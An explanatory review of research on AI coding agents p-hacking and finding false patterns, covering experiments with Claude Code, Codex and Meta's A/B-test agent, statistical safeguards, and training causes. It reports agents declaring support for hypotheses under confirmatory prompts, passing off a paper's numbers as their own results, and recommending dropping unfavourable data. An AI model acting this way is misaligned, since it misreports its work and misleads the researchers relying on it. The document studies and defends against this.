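P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would p-hack for a user. They ran 640 sessions on data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure, which works out at ten sessions for each combination of paper, prompt and agent.

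Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But one kind of request still got them to search systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates grew most where the study design left the analyst the most freedom. In a randomised experiment, an analyst can simply compare the two groups. With survey records, the analyst has to choose whom to include and which differences between people to adjust for, so there are more chances for some analysis to give a large estimate by accident.

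The agents gave stable estimates when nobody pushed them, so they probably inflated the others to comply with the user, not because they were confused. However, the refusals are weak evidence that the agents recognised noise. An agent can refuse to hunt for significance because of how the user asked, and it might also refuse if the data contained a strong effect. All four papers had reported little or no effect, so the experiment could not show whether the agents were responding to the data or to the request.

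Balani and Panda varied the data as well as the request. They gave a language model one of four summaries of results and one of four instructions, and collected 30 responses for each combination. The summaries showed:

- a real effect
- an apparent effect that differences in the length of the responses explained
- no effect in a study with 120 observations
- no clear effect in a study with only 24

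The table shows how often a judge model, given the correct interpretation, found that a response got the substance wrong.

| Summary | Neutral description | Honest assessment | Strongest positive case | Harshest criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect explained by length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, 120 observations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Unclear, 24 observations | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

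The model never claimed that the larger null result showed an effect, even when told to argue for one. The judge found that the tone changed in 90% of those responses, but the substance stayed correct.

Most of the responses behind the 100% for the smaller study did not invent an effect either, but they presented the study as good evidence that there was none, when its results were too imprecise to show that. On one measure, its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024, so it was compatible with no change but also with a fall almost as large as the 0.192 rise in the summary with a real effect. The interval for the larger study ran only from −0.006 to 0.004.

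When asked for harsh criticism, the model doubted a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, usually citing the sample size or the suspiciously uniform results. It was partly following its instruction, which was to look only for weaknesses. But users who ask for harsh criticism to guard against false patterns may also end up dismissing real effects.

These results come from one summary of each kind, so they show how the model handled four particular sets of numbers. The summaries already contained the relevant statistical tests, and the model could not keep running new analyses until one looked significant, as the agents in the 640 sessions could.

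### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

When an agent runs its own analysis, the user's wishes can influence its estimates or the conclusion it draws from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (also titled *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*). They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In earlier research, 73 human teams had answered the same question with the same data.

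Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a confirmatory one, which told it to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis. A negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
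| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

With the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code almost always declared support, although about three quarters of its estimates were still not significantly negative. Its methods also changed considerably. Its use of ordinary least-squares regression fell from 60% to 22%, and its use of clustered standard errors, which allow for similarities between people in the same group, fell from 36% to 20%. Results often look more certain than they are without clustered errors, so this second drop may explain part of the small rise in significant estimates.

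A milder prompt told the agents that they were social scientists who believed in the hypothesis. The average estimate barely moved for either agent, and the number of supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With 20 runs each, changes that small could easily be due to chance. The prompt that told Claude Code what to select had a much clearer effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues say Claude Code changed its verdict mainly because its plans often lacked a decision rule. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

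Missing rules cannot fully explain this, though. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. A rule in the plan offered little protection when the same agent wrote it, knew which answer the user wanted and decided whether to follow it. One run acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary, then chose a loose count of estimates over its main test, which was not significant. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

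Nobody knows the true effect in the immigration data, so they are not null data. In the original study, 8 of 72 human teams also concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The experiment therefore can't show that Claude Code's 18 verdicts were false, but it shows that the instruction caused most of them.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not affect them in three others. Fourteen models analysed the data for a user who wanted either to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. The most accurate models' estimates generally moved in the direction the user wanted. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply when the user wanted to show that prices did not rise.

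Allen and Peterson conclude that more accurate models are less resistant to pressure, but their measure of resistance exaggerates this pattern. It divides the fall in a model's estimate by the estimate it gave under the neutral prompt. If pressure lowers two models' estimates by 1.5 percentage points each, a model that started at a reasonable 2% loses three quarters of its estimate, while one that started at an absurd 15% loses only a tenth and so looks much more resistant. A model that never found the effect also has no finding to abandon under pressure.

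The four models' results still show that pressure, in this case to dismiss a real effect as noise, can move an agent away from an answer it was able to find. The main measures do not show separately how often a hopeful user led a model to report price rises in the three departments that had none, which would be the closer test of apophenia.

Wording a request as a question may reduce the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the input was a question instead of a statement or a belief. Those tests did not involve analysing a dataset, so they don't show how well this would work for data-analysis agents.

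### When the right answer is that no result exists

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), includes a small test of whether agents admit when they cannot reproduce a result. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, contains 221 tasks from 54 published papers. Ten of the tasks lack necessary data or code, so the agent should report that it cannot reproduce the finding. The agents were Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Each attempted every task three times, giving 30 answers per agent on the impossible tasks for each set of materials.

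| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct answers | Codex, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Available data and code | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The same, with the published paper | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| The same, with the paper and a confirmatory prompt | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Under the confirmatory prompt, the agents' task was to find the defensible results closest to those in the paper. When they failed, they tended to present the paper's numbers as results of their own analysis.

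The study describes both agents as sensitive to the confirmatory prompt, but for Claude Code it compares the last row with the first. Access to the paper had already made Claude Code worse at recognising an impossible task, and the prompt made no clear difference after that. Only Codex became worse because of the prompt. That result comes from only ten tasks, and as few as three of them could account for the fall of nine correct answers.

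On the full benchmark, the same prompt raised Codex's accuracy from 65% to 74% when Codex had the paper. The share of tasks it left unanswered fell from 12% to under 1%. Pressure to reach a known result apparently made Codex persist, which helped when the result could be computed but led it to make one up when it could not.

These tasks test whether an agent will say it has nothing to report when a plausible answer is available. Both agents could do this perfectly until they saw the published numbers. The tasks do not test whether an agent can recognise noise, because noticing a missing file requires no judgement about randomness.

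### Product experiments at Meta

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps Meta's staff retrieve and check the results of such tests. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and conventional code calculates the numbers. The model therefore cannot make up figures for its tables, but it can still choose misleading comparisons.

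Daley and colleagues report that the agent recommended p-hacking in "a number of sessions", for example by suggesting that staff remove days with unfavourable readings. Some staff also asked the agent to help them find or justify a significant result, and it occasionally did.

Removing a few days can make a false positive much more likely. In a two-week test of a change that does nothing, with equally noisy and independent days, the chance of a significant result in the change's favour is 2.5%. That chance rises to about 6% if the agent drops the worst day after seeing the data, and to about 12% if it drops the worst two.

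Daley and colleagues also note that time limits how many comparisons a human analyst can make in such a search, whereas the agent can check another metric or time window in seconds.

Meta now audits completed sessions for three warning signs: searches across metrics or time windows for a significant result, exclusions chosen after seeing the data, and tests extended after their results were known. An analyst who checks a test at its planned end and again after doubling its length has two chances of a false positive, which raises the rate from 5% to about 8%. Meta allows open-ended searching when staff are debugging a problem, but expects them to decide on product launches using the metrics and duration they fixed beforehand.

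The account shows that the problem occurs in real use, but it gives no rate. A count of flagged sessions would not be a false-positive rate, because the audit flags suspicious requests from staff as well as suspicious proposals from the agent, and because nobody knows which product changes had no effect. Replaying the same requests on tests in which both groups saw the same version would provide data with no real effect to find. Repeating this with neutral requests would show how many of the false findings were due to the hopeful wording.

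## Checks that bound false findings from outside the model

A user who wants fewer false findings can write a stricter prompt, as Liu did with the 5% rule, but the agent then has to apply the rule to itself. Other procedures limit what can be claimed from the model's findings without changing the model. They can also work without detailed knowledge of a particular model's behaviour, which is useful because that knowledge goes out of date quickly.

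Gunsilius and colleagues encountered this when they repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played researchers with strong views on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of the 18 agents playing opponents of immigration reported that immigration significantly reduces support for welfare, and 9 of the 19 playing supporters reported a significant increase. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But Luna led with a significant result in almost every job-programme trial where the programme had no effect.

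### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

When an agent prefers analyses with low p-values, the p-value it reports overstates the evidence. To correct it, we need to know how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when the result looks good. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this by rerunning the agent:

1. Save the program for the agent's chosen analysis and the p-value it gave, u.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data, usually a tenth of the participants, and run the saved program on each.
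3. Separate the subsamples where the program gives a p-value of u or less from the rest.
4. Give each of many fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample. Each copy chooses and describes its own analysis, and only then compares it with the original.
5. Calculate how often the copies chose the original analysis on the favourable subsamples (a₁) and on the others (a₀).

The correction is then

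corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

This is Bayes' rule. If the treatment does nothing, a share u of datasets will give a p-value of u or less. The numerator is the share of datasets where the p-value is that low and the agent chooses the analysis, and the denominator is the share where the agent chooses the analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the p-value is that low, the p-value stays the same.

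Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the method on a simple selector whose correction they could calculate exactly. It looks at six independent outcomes, none with a real effect. With probability 0.8 it reports the outcome with the lowest p-value, and otherwise it reports one at random. The correct p-value is

H(u) = 0.2u + 0.8(1 − (1 − u)⁶)

The first term covers the random choices, which need no correction. In the second term, 1 − (1 − u)⁶ is the probability that the lowest of six p-values is u or less. For a reported p-value of 0.01, this probability is 0.0585, so H is 0.002 + 0.0468, or about 0.049.

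This selector chooses a given outcome 81% of the time when that outcome's p-value is 0.01 or less, and 16% of the time otherwise. Putting these rates into the rerun formula also gives 0.049. Bonferroni's correction for six tests would give 0.06, which is slightly too strict because it doesn't account for the random choices. With 100 reruns in each group, the estimated correction led to the same conclusion as the exact one on 98% of 400 simulated datasets.

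The table shows the results for Luna. Gunsilius and colleagues counted a finding as significant only if the upper 95% limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05, to allow for the limited number of reruns.

| Data | Reruns per finding | Significant before correction | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated job programme, no effect | 640 | 98% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
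| Data from three real studies, no effect | 240 | 97% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Job programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Job programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives, but the final rates are imprecise. They come from 5 findings out of 99 and 6 out of 102, so the true rates could be as high as 11% or 12%. For a fixed number of reruns, the theory also guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most about 10% in large datasets, though this limit approaches 5% as the number of reruns grows.

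Luna's choice of analysis and the correction both reduced detection. For the smaller effect, Luna's chosen analyses were significant on 67.9% of fresh datasets, compared with 78.8% for the employment test chosen in advance, partly because Luna sometimes chose an outcome that the programme had not changed. The correction then lowered detection to 49.5%. An analyst who already knows which outcome matters would do better to specify the test beforehand and skip the reruns.

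The reruns are also slow. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the saved program. Many of the reruns were uninformative because Luna rarely chose the same analysis twice. It repeated its original choice on about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others, so 400 reruns on unfavourable subsamples produce about one match. For 19 of the 99 findings in the first row, no copy repeated the original choice, so the researchers could not estimate a correction and counted the finding as not significant.

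The method works better when the task leaves fewer choices. In a separate test on immigration and welfare, Luna compared six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123). It had described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it repeated the choice on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and its upper limit was also below 0.05, so the finding remained significant. On the restaurant data, nearly 3,000 reruns raised Luna's p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Its upper limit was 0.052, so that finding was no longer significant by the researchers' rule.

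The least certain assumption is that the agent selects the same way on a subsample as on the full data. If a rival outcome shows a clear effect among 2,000 participants but not among 200, the agent may choose differently on the full data, and more reruns on small samples will not reveal this. Agents can also react to the subsampling itself. In early tests, some noticed that the codebook gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain the discrepancy, so the researchers began editing the codebook for every rerun.

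The method also needs the same analysis to come up repeatedly, which is unlikely after a prompt such as "find me something interesting". The copies must describe their analyses truthfully and match them correctly. The subsampled units, such as people or whole countries, must be independent, which rules out ordinary time series. The correction covers only the agent's choices, not a user's decision to rewrite the prompt after seeing a disappointing result. It also does not repair an analysis whose p-value was invalid to begin with.

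### Shuffled data as a control

Rewolinski and colleagues compare an agent's answers on real data with its answers after they have shuffled every column, whereas the replay correction concerns how an agent chooses an analysis. For each of their 11 questions, GPT-5.2-Codex completed 100 runs on the real data and 100 on shuffled data. They also varied the runs in ways that should not affect a good analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced or rearranged the column names, or told the agent that they strongly believed the answer was yes or no.

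They then apply two checks to the answers, which again range from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The Yes check requires the average answer on the real data to be reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the two distributions of answers. Overlap ranges from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical), and the agent passes if it is below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows some of them.

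| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do students do better with fewer students per teacher? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
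| Does children's copying vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

A user who ran the agent once could have got a yes on any of the 11 questions, including the six that failed at least one check.

Some individual answers on pure noise were worse than the averages suggest. In one run, the agent tested whether having children reduces affairs and got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but it still answered 80. In another, it found no link between age and children's copying, but several locations differed significantly on one measure (lowest p-value about 0.006), and it answered 70.

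A second copy of the agent was poor at predicting how stable an answer is, though asking it would take less compute than 200 runs. Even on the real data, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with what happened. Most of them fell between 30 and 70, whether the original answer was typical or extreme.

For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs on the real data were usually enough to reach the same verdict as all 100. But the question about students per teacher needed around 50 runs before even half the attempts agreed with the full result, and the mortgage question needed nearly all 100.

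The comparison data can contain a weak effect instead of pure noise. A school, for example, might want to hire teachers only if the effect on results is large enough to matter. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore tried a control in which the predictors explained 1% of the variance. Two of the five datasets that had passed both checks no longer passed, because the agent often answered yes on this control too.

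Even the strictest of these controls cannot detect a coincidence in the real data. Suppose a useless drug happens to look effective in one trial, with a p-value of 0.01. Every run on the real data would use the same sample and could answer yes. Shuffling would remove the coincidence, so the agent would answer no on the shuffled data, and the finding would pass both checks. The checks can expose an agent that answers yes regardless of the data or gives inconsistent answers across runs, but they do not limit false positives to 5%.

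An agent can fail the Overlap check without responding to noise. For the question about students per teacher, the average answer rose from 17 on shuffled data to 56 on real data, so the data clearly affected it. The overlap was still large because the answers on real data were widely scattered. Shuffling every column separately also destroys relationships among the predictors, such as the one between age and years of marriage, so the agent may behave differently than it would on realistic data with no effect.

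### Fixing each analysis before its data arrive

A more direct protection is to keep the agent from seeing outcomes until it has fixed the analysis. Researchers usually do this by splitting the data into one part for exploration and another for the final test, but the exploratory part then contributes nothing to the final estimate. He and colleagues avoid this loss with a rule called Lock Before Reveal, designed for experiments whose results arrive in batches. The software fixes the analysis before each batch. It then reveals the outcomes, permanently records the estimate for that batch, and lets the agent use the results to improve the analysis of the next batch. The final estimate averages all the batches.

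The agent's task is to predict each person's outcome from earlier records, so that the analysis can subtract the predictable part. Suppose an experiment assigns half its users to a new shop design that has no effect, and one user will spend £13 either way. If the agent predicted £10, the user contributes

2 × (13 − 10) = +£6 in the treatment group, or −£6 in the control group

These are equally likely, so the average contribution is zero. A better prediction, £12, would give +£2 or −£2, which also average zero. Good predictions make the estimate more precise and bad ones make it less precise, but neither biases it. This holds only if the agent makes the prediction before it knows the user's group and outcome. An agent that sees the results first can choose whichever predictions make the treatment look best.

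In the experiments with no effect, the rule lowered the eleven models' false-positive rates from 9.6–12.5% to 5.4–7.9%. When the researchers took the analyses proposed under the rule, ran them on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rates rose to 8.8–12.1%. The analyses were the same, so the protection came from the order of events.

The average rate under the rule was 6.8% (uncertainty range 5.9% to 7.8%), still above 5%. But the models' first analyses, which involved no search, had a rate of 7.5%, so the remaining excess probably has little to do with searching. It may partly reflect bad luck in the random assignments, because the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.9% to 95.0% of the time in a separate check with 2,000 fresh assignments.

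Unlike many protections, the rule can also improve precision. In experiments with a known effect, agents that followed it produced intervals 13% to 17% narrower than those from an analysis with no adjustment. Narrowing an interval by 15% would otherwise take about 38% more participants. When He and colleagues instead set aside three of the ten batches for exploration, the intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing that data widened them more than the better predictions narrowed them.

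The guarantee depends on random assignment with known probabilities, so it does not cover surveys or historical records where people chose their own treatment. Someone also has to stop the agent from seeing each batch early. The experiment must end at a time fixed in advance, because stopping as soon as the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive.

Every batch must also measure the same effect. An agent may change how it predicts earnings, but if it switches from earnings to debt halfway through, the average will combine two different effects. The rule would therefore not have solved the job-programme problem as Gunsilius and colleagues posed it, because the agent in that problem could choose which outcome to study. The rule could help once someone had fixed the outcome.

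### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data. This works less well when a language model produces the data by labelling existing text, because a researcher could try prompts in private until the labels support a hypothesis, then register that prompt and run it again. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the full procedure together with a list of eligible future models. The researcher must then use the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance.

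The researchers tested this with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, the models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or AI. The researchers assumed that people had written them all and counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% as AI-written. In the other task, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so the researchers counted a hack if a model chose it at least 53% of the time.

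In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks disappeared on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven hacks worked on the model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. The wait for the next model was usually short, with a median of 10.3 days.

However, the threshold for a hack in the diary task, 53 out of 100, was very low. If the answers were fair coin flips, 31% of prompts would reach it by chance. A one-sided 5% test would require 59, and only two of the 184 usable results were that high. Across all the models, 76% of the results were below 53%, which is close to the 73% of hacks that disappeared. A hack's success on one model therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of its success on the next.

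In the review task, a hack on one model better predicted a hack on the next. Only 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of hacks survived on the next model. For example, asking for ten labels at a time produced a hack on three models in a row. The method assumes that a prompt that misleads one model will usually fail to mislead the next, but these results suggest that how well this assumption holds depends on the task.

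Registration still matters even if newer models make fewer mistakes. Four of the six models released after the researchers registered their plan allowed at least one hack, so someone free to try all 11 combinations could have found a hack. A dishonest researcher could still register many plans and publish only the successful one. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making plans public after a delay.

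The method also uses the same dataset. A new model will make different labelling errors from the old one, but if a useless drug looked effective in a trial by chance, the new model will analyse the same misleading results. Thomas and colleagues suggest that autonomous research agents should also commit to a procedure before the confirming model exists. For an agent that analyses existing measurements, this would prevent someone from tuning the prompt to one model, but testing the finding itself would still require new data.

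### Sequential tests with e-values

An agent investigating a hypothesis may want to run one test after another and stop when the evidence is strong enough. With ordinary p-values, every extra look adds a chance of a false positive. E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the effect does not exist. It works like the payout on a £1 bet that the effect exists, because nobody can expect to profit from a series of such bets if it doesn't.

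The earlier test for a repeating HTT block with occasional errors is an example. It multiplied the odds of a repeat by 1.8 after each match and by 0.2 after each mismatch. Matches and mismatches are equally likely for fair flips, so the average multiplier is 1. If someone starts with £1 and bets all their money on each fair flip at these multipliers, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, no matter how long the sequence runs or when they stop. Six matches in a row from the start would turn the £1 into about £34.

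An analyst can also convert p-values into e-values. One standard formula is

e = 1 / (2√p)

P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 become 5, 2.5 and 1, and their product is 12.5. This is below 20, so the analyst cannot yet claim an effect at the 5% level but may run another test. If that test gave a p-value of 0.04, the product would rise to about 31. The drawback of being able to continue is a stricter standard for a single test, which would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 by this formula.

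In 2025, Kexin Huang and colleagues built this kind of test into POPPER, an agent that looks for ways to disprove a hypothesis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, explain that POPPER designs a series of tests, converts their p-values into e-values and combines the evidence while controlling the false-positive rate. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time.

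The guarantee requires each e-value to have an average of at most 1 given everything the agent already knows. An agent that looks at the data before choosing a test can break this condition. Suppose at every step it runs two independent tests of effects that do not exist and keeps the better result. The formula above gives these results an average e-value of 4/3. After ten steps the product of the e-values averages about 18, when it should average at most 1, so the 1 in 20 limit no longer applies.

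A valid test can also have little to do with the hypothesis. Fa and Culjak cite a false positive that POPPER's developers reported. The agent found a significant association between genetic variation and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and took it as evidence of gene regulation where there was none. E-values control how often chance produces strong evidence, but someone still has to judge what that evidence supports.

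### Asking agents to refute a finding

Fa and Culjak propose making attempts at refutation a standard part of research with agents. An agent that produces a finding would also look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn it. Authors would submit a working copy of their analysis, and reviewers would use another agent to try to break the main claim. Researchers have often skipped such checks because they take time, but agents make them much faster.

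To show why this is needed, they gave two agents the same US health survey and required both to use defensible methods. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. The first reported that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported a p-value of 0.855.

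The two agents' estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe the conclusions as conflicting. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. That interval is more than twice as wide as the first agent's, so the second agent's conclusion mainly reflects an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small association.

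An agent that tries to refute findings could dismiss real effects, as Balani and Panda's model did when asked for harsh criticism. Before relying on such an agent, reviewers should test it on data with known effects as well as on null data.

Fa and Culjak also argue that more analysis of existing databases, which POPPER uses to test hypotheses, may never separate two explanations that fit the same records equally well. They would therefore treat an agent's conclusions in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

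## Why training may favour finding a pattern

Each stage of training could in principle teach a model to prefer a pattern to "no pattern", but the evidence differs from stage to stage. Here, a cause counts as shown if researchers changed one part of training and the behaviour changed with it, supported if the evidence fits it but also fits another explanation, and conjectured if it is only plausible.

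### Pretraining rewards the right probabilities

Pretraining, the first stage of training, does not seem to favour finding a pattern. It produces a base model by minimising log loss, which for a fair coin is lowest on average when the forecast is 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole texts. If a base model gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce its loss, so little of this error should remain after pretraining. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good outputs.

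A well-calibrated model can still write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. Nothing in ordinary text predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date should spread its probability over all 365 days. If it writes a date, that date will almost certainly be wrong. They prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong.

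The same thing could happen with a random series of numbers. A base model might be very unsure which rule is right, if any, and still write one down, because generating text means picking one answer from a spread of probabilities. How often it writes "there is no rule" depends on what usually follows a request to find a rule in its training text.

The training text may contain far more puzzles with answers than puzzles without, and more studies that found an effect than studies that found none. If so, training with log loss would make the model likely to give a pattern whenever someone asks for one. Researchers could test this conjecture by counting how often, in the training text, a request for a pattern is followed by the answer "none", then changing that proportion and training again.

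Researchers can trace a model's habit to its source, at least for smaller bodies of text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Storing noise in the weights

A model can also reduce its loss on a finite dataset by memorising the noise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed this by training image classifiers on random labels, which the networks learned perfectly without any change to the training settings. On new images from a ten-class dataset, they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was puzzling. Networks that can fit random labels are not limited to simple rules, yet they predict new images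 well when trained on real labels.

Language models can store noise too. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates their capacity at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 million parameters could store about 28 million coin flips. Measuring this took a million training steps, each on 2,048 sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different set-up and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, but capacity again grew in proportion to the model's size.

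When there is too much noise to memorise, a model can learn what the noise looks like in general, which is more useful. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model, on random sequences with an entropy of 704 bits each. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode each sequence, 364 more than necessary, because it predicted patterns that weren't there. After training on the largest dataset, it needed about 840 bits for random sequences it had never seen, which cut the excess to about 136. It had not compressed any of the training sequences below 704 bits, so it had not memorised any particular sequence.

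Models can therefore memorise noise, but this is a weak explanation for why they invent rules. A model that has stored one random series can repeat it, but this doesn't give it a rule for the next one. Inventing a rule also doesn't require memorised noise, just as a person can claim that tails is due without remembering any earlier series of coin flips.

### Preference training and typical answers

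In preference training, people rate or compare a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses that would earn a high rating. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as. The best possible result under these two pressures is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

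If people like one answer slightly better, training can make a model much more likely to give it, without teaching the model anything false about random digits. Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, and the reward for answering 7 is 0.2 higher than for the others. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the probability of 7 by exp(4), or about 55, relative to the rest. After rescaling, the probability of 7 is about 86%, and that of every other digit is less than 2%.

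Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that such preferences are widespread because people favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the response that a base model considered likelier more helpful. In their model,

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

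and α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters did lean towards typical text. Putting this reward into the first formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This works like lowering the temperature, except that it permanently changes the model.

If all ten digits start at 10%, typicality bias doesn't change their probabilities. But if one digit starts at 13% and the rest share what is left equally, raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives that digit 33%, and the tenth power gives it 68%. A slight imbalance in the base model can thus become a large one, much like the difference Gu and colleagues found between base and post-trained models' digits.

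The evidence supports typicality bias as a cause of narrower output but does not prove it. The paired responses were matched on correctness but could still differ in clarity, and responses to which a base model assigns high probability may also be easier to read. A stronger test would remove the bias from the preference data and retrain the model.

Other evidence points to the same stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions each got a set of answers that all meant the same thing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among options chose the same one in over 94% of requests, and it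 also attributes this to post-training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are too varied for the task, and that training on examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

Narrower output could make invented patterns less common. Suppose a base model, asked to explain a random series, has a 40% chance of replying "no apparent rule" and a 3% chance of giving each of twenty different rules, so that 60% of its replies are false patterns. If training narrows the output by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, the total for the twenty rules falls to 10%, because each rule is less typical than "no apparent rule". Preference training would increase false patterns here only if raters preferred being given a rule. They may well do so, but typicality bias alone does not imply it.

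### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, have a more direct explanation for why post-training leaves models willing to bluff. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, then

expected score of guessing = p − (1 − p) × penalty for an error

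and the expected score of abstaining is 0. Without a penalty, guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking one of 365 birthdays. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), guessing pays only if p is above t. A penalty of 3 points, for example, makes it worthwhile to answer only with more than 75% confidence.

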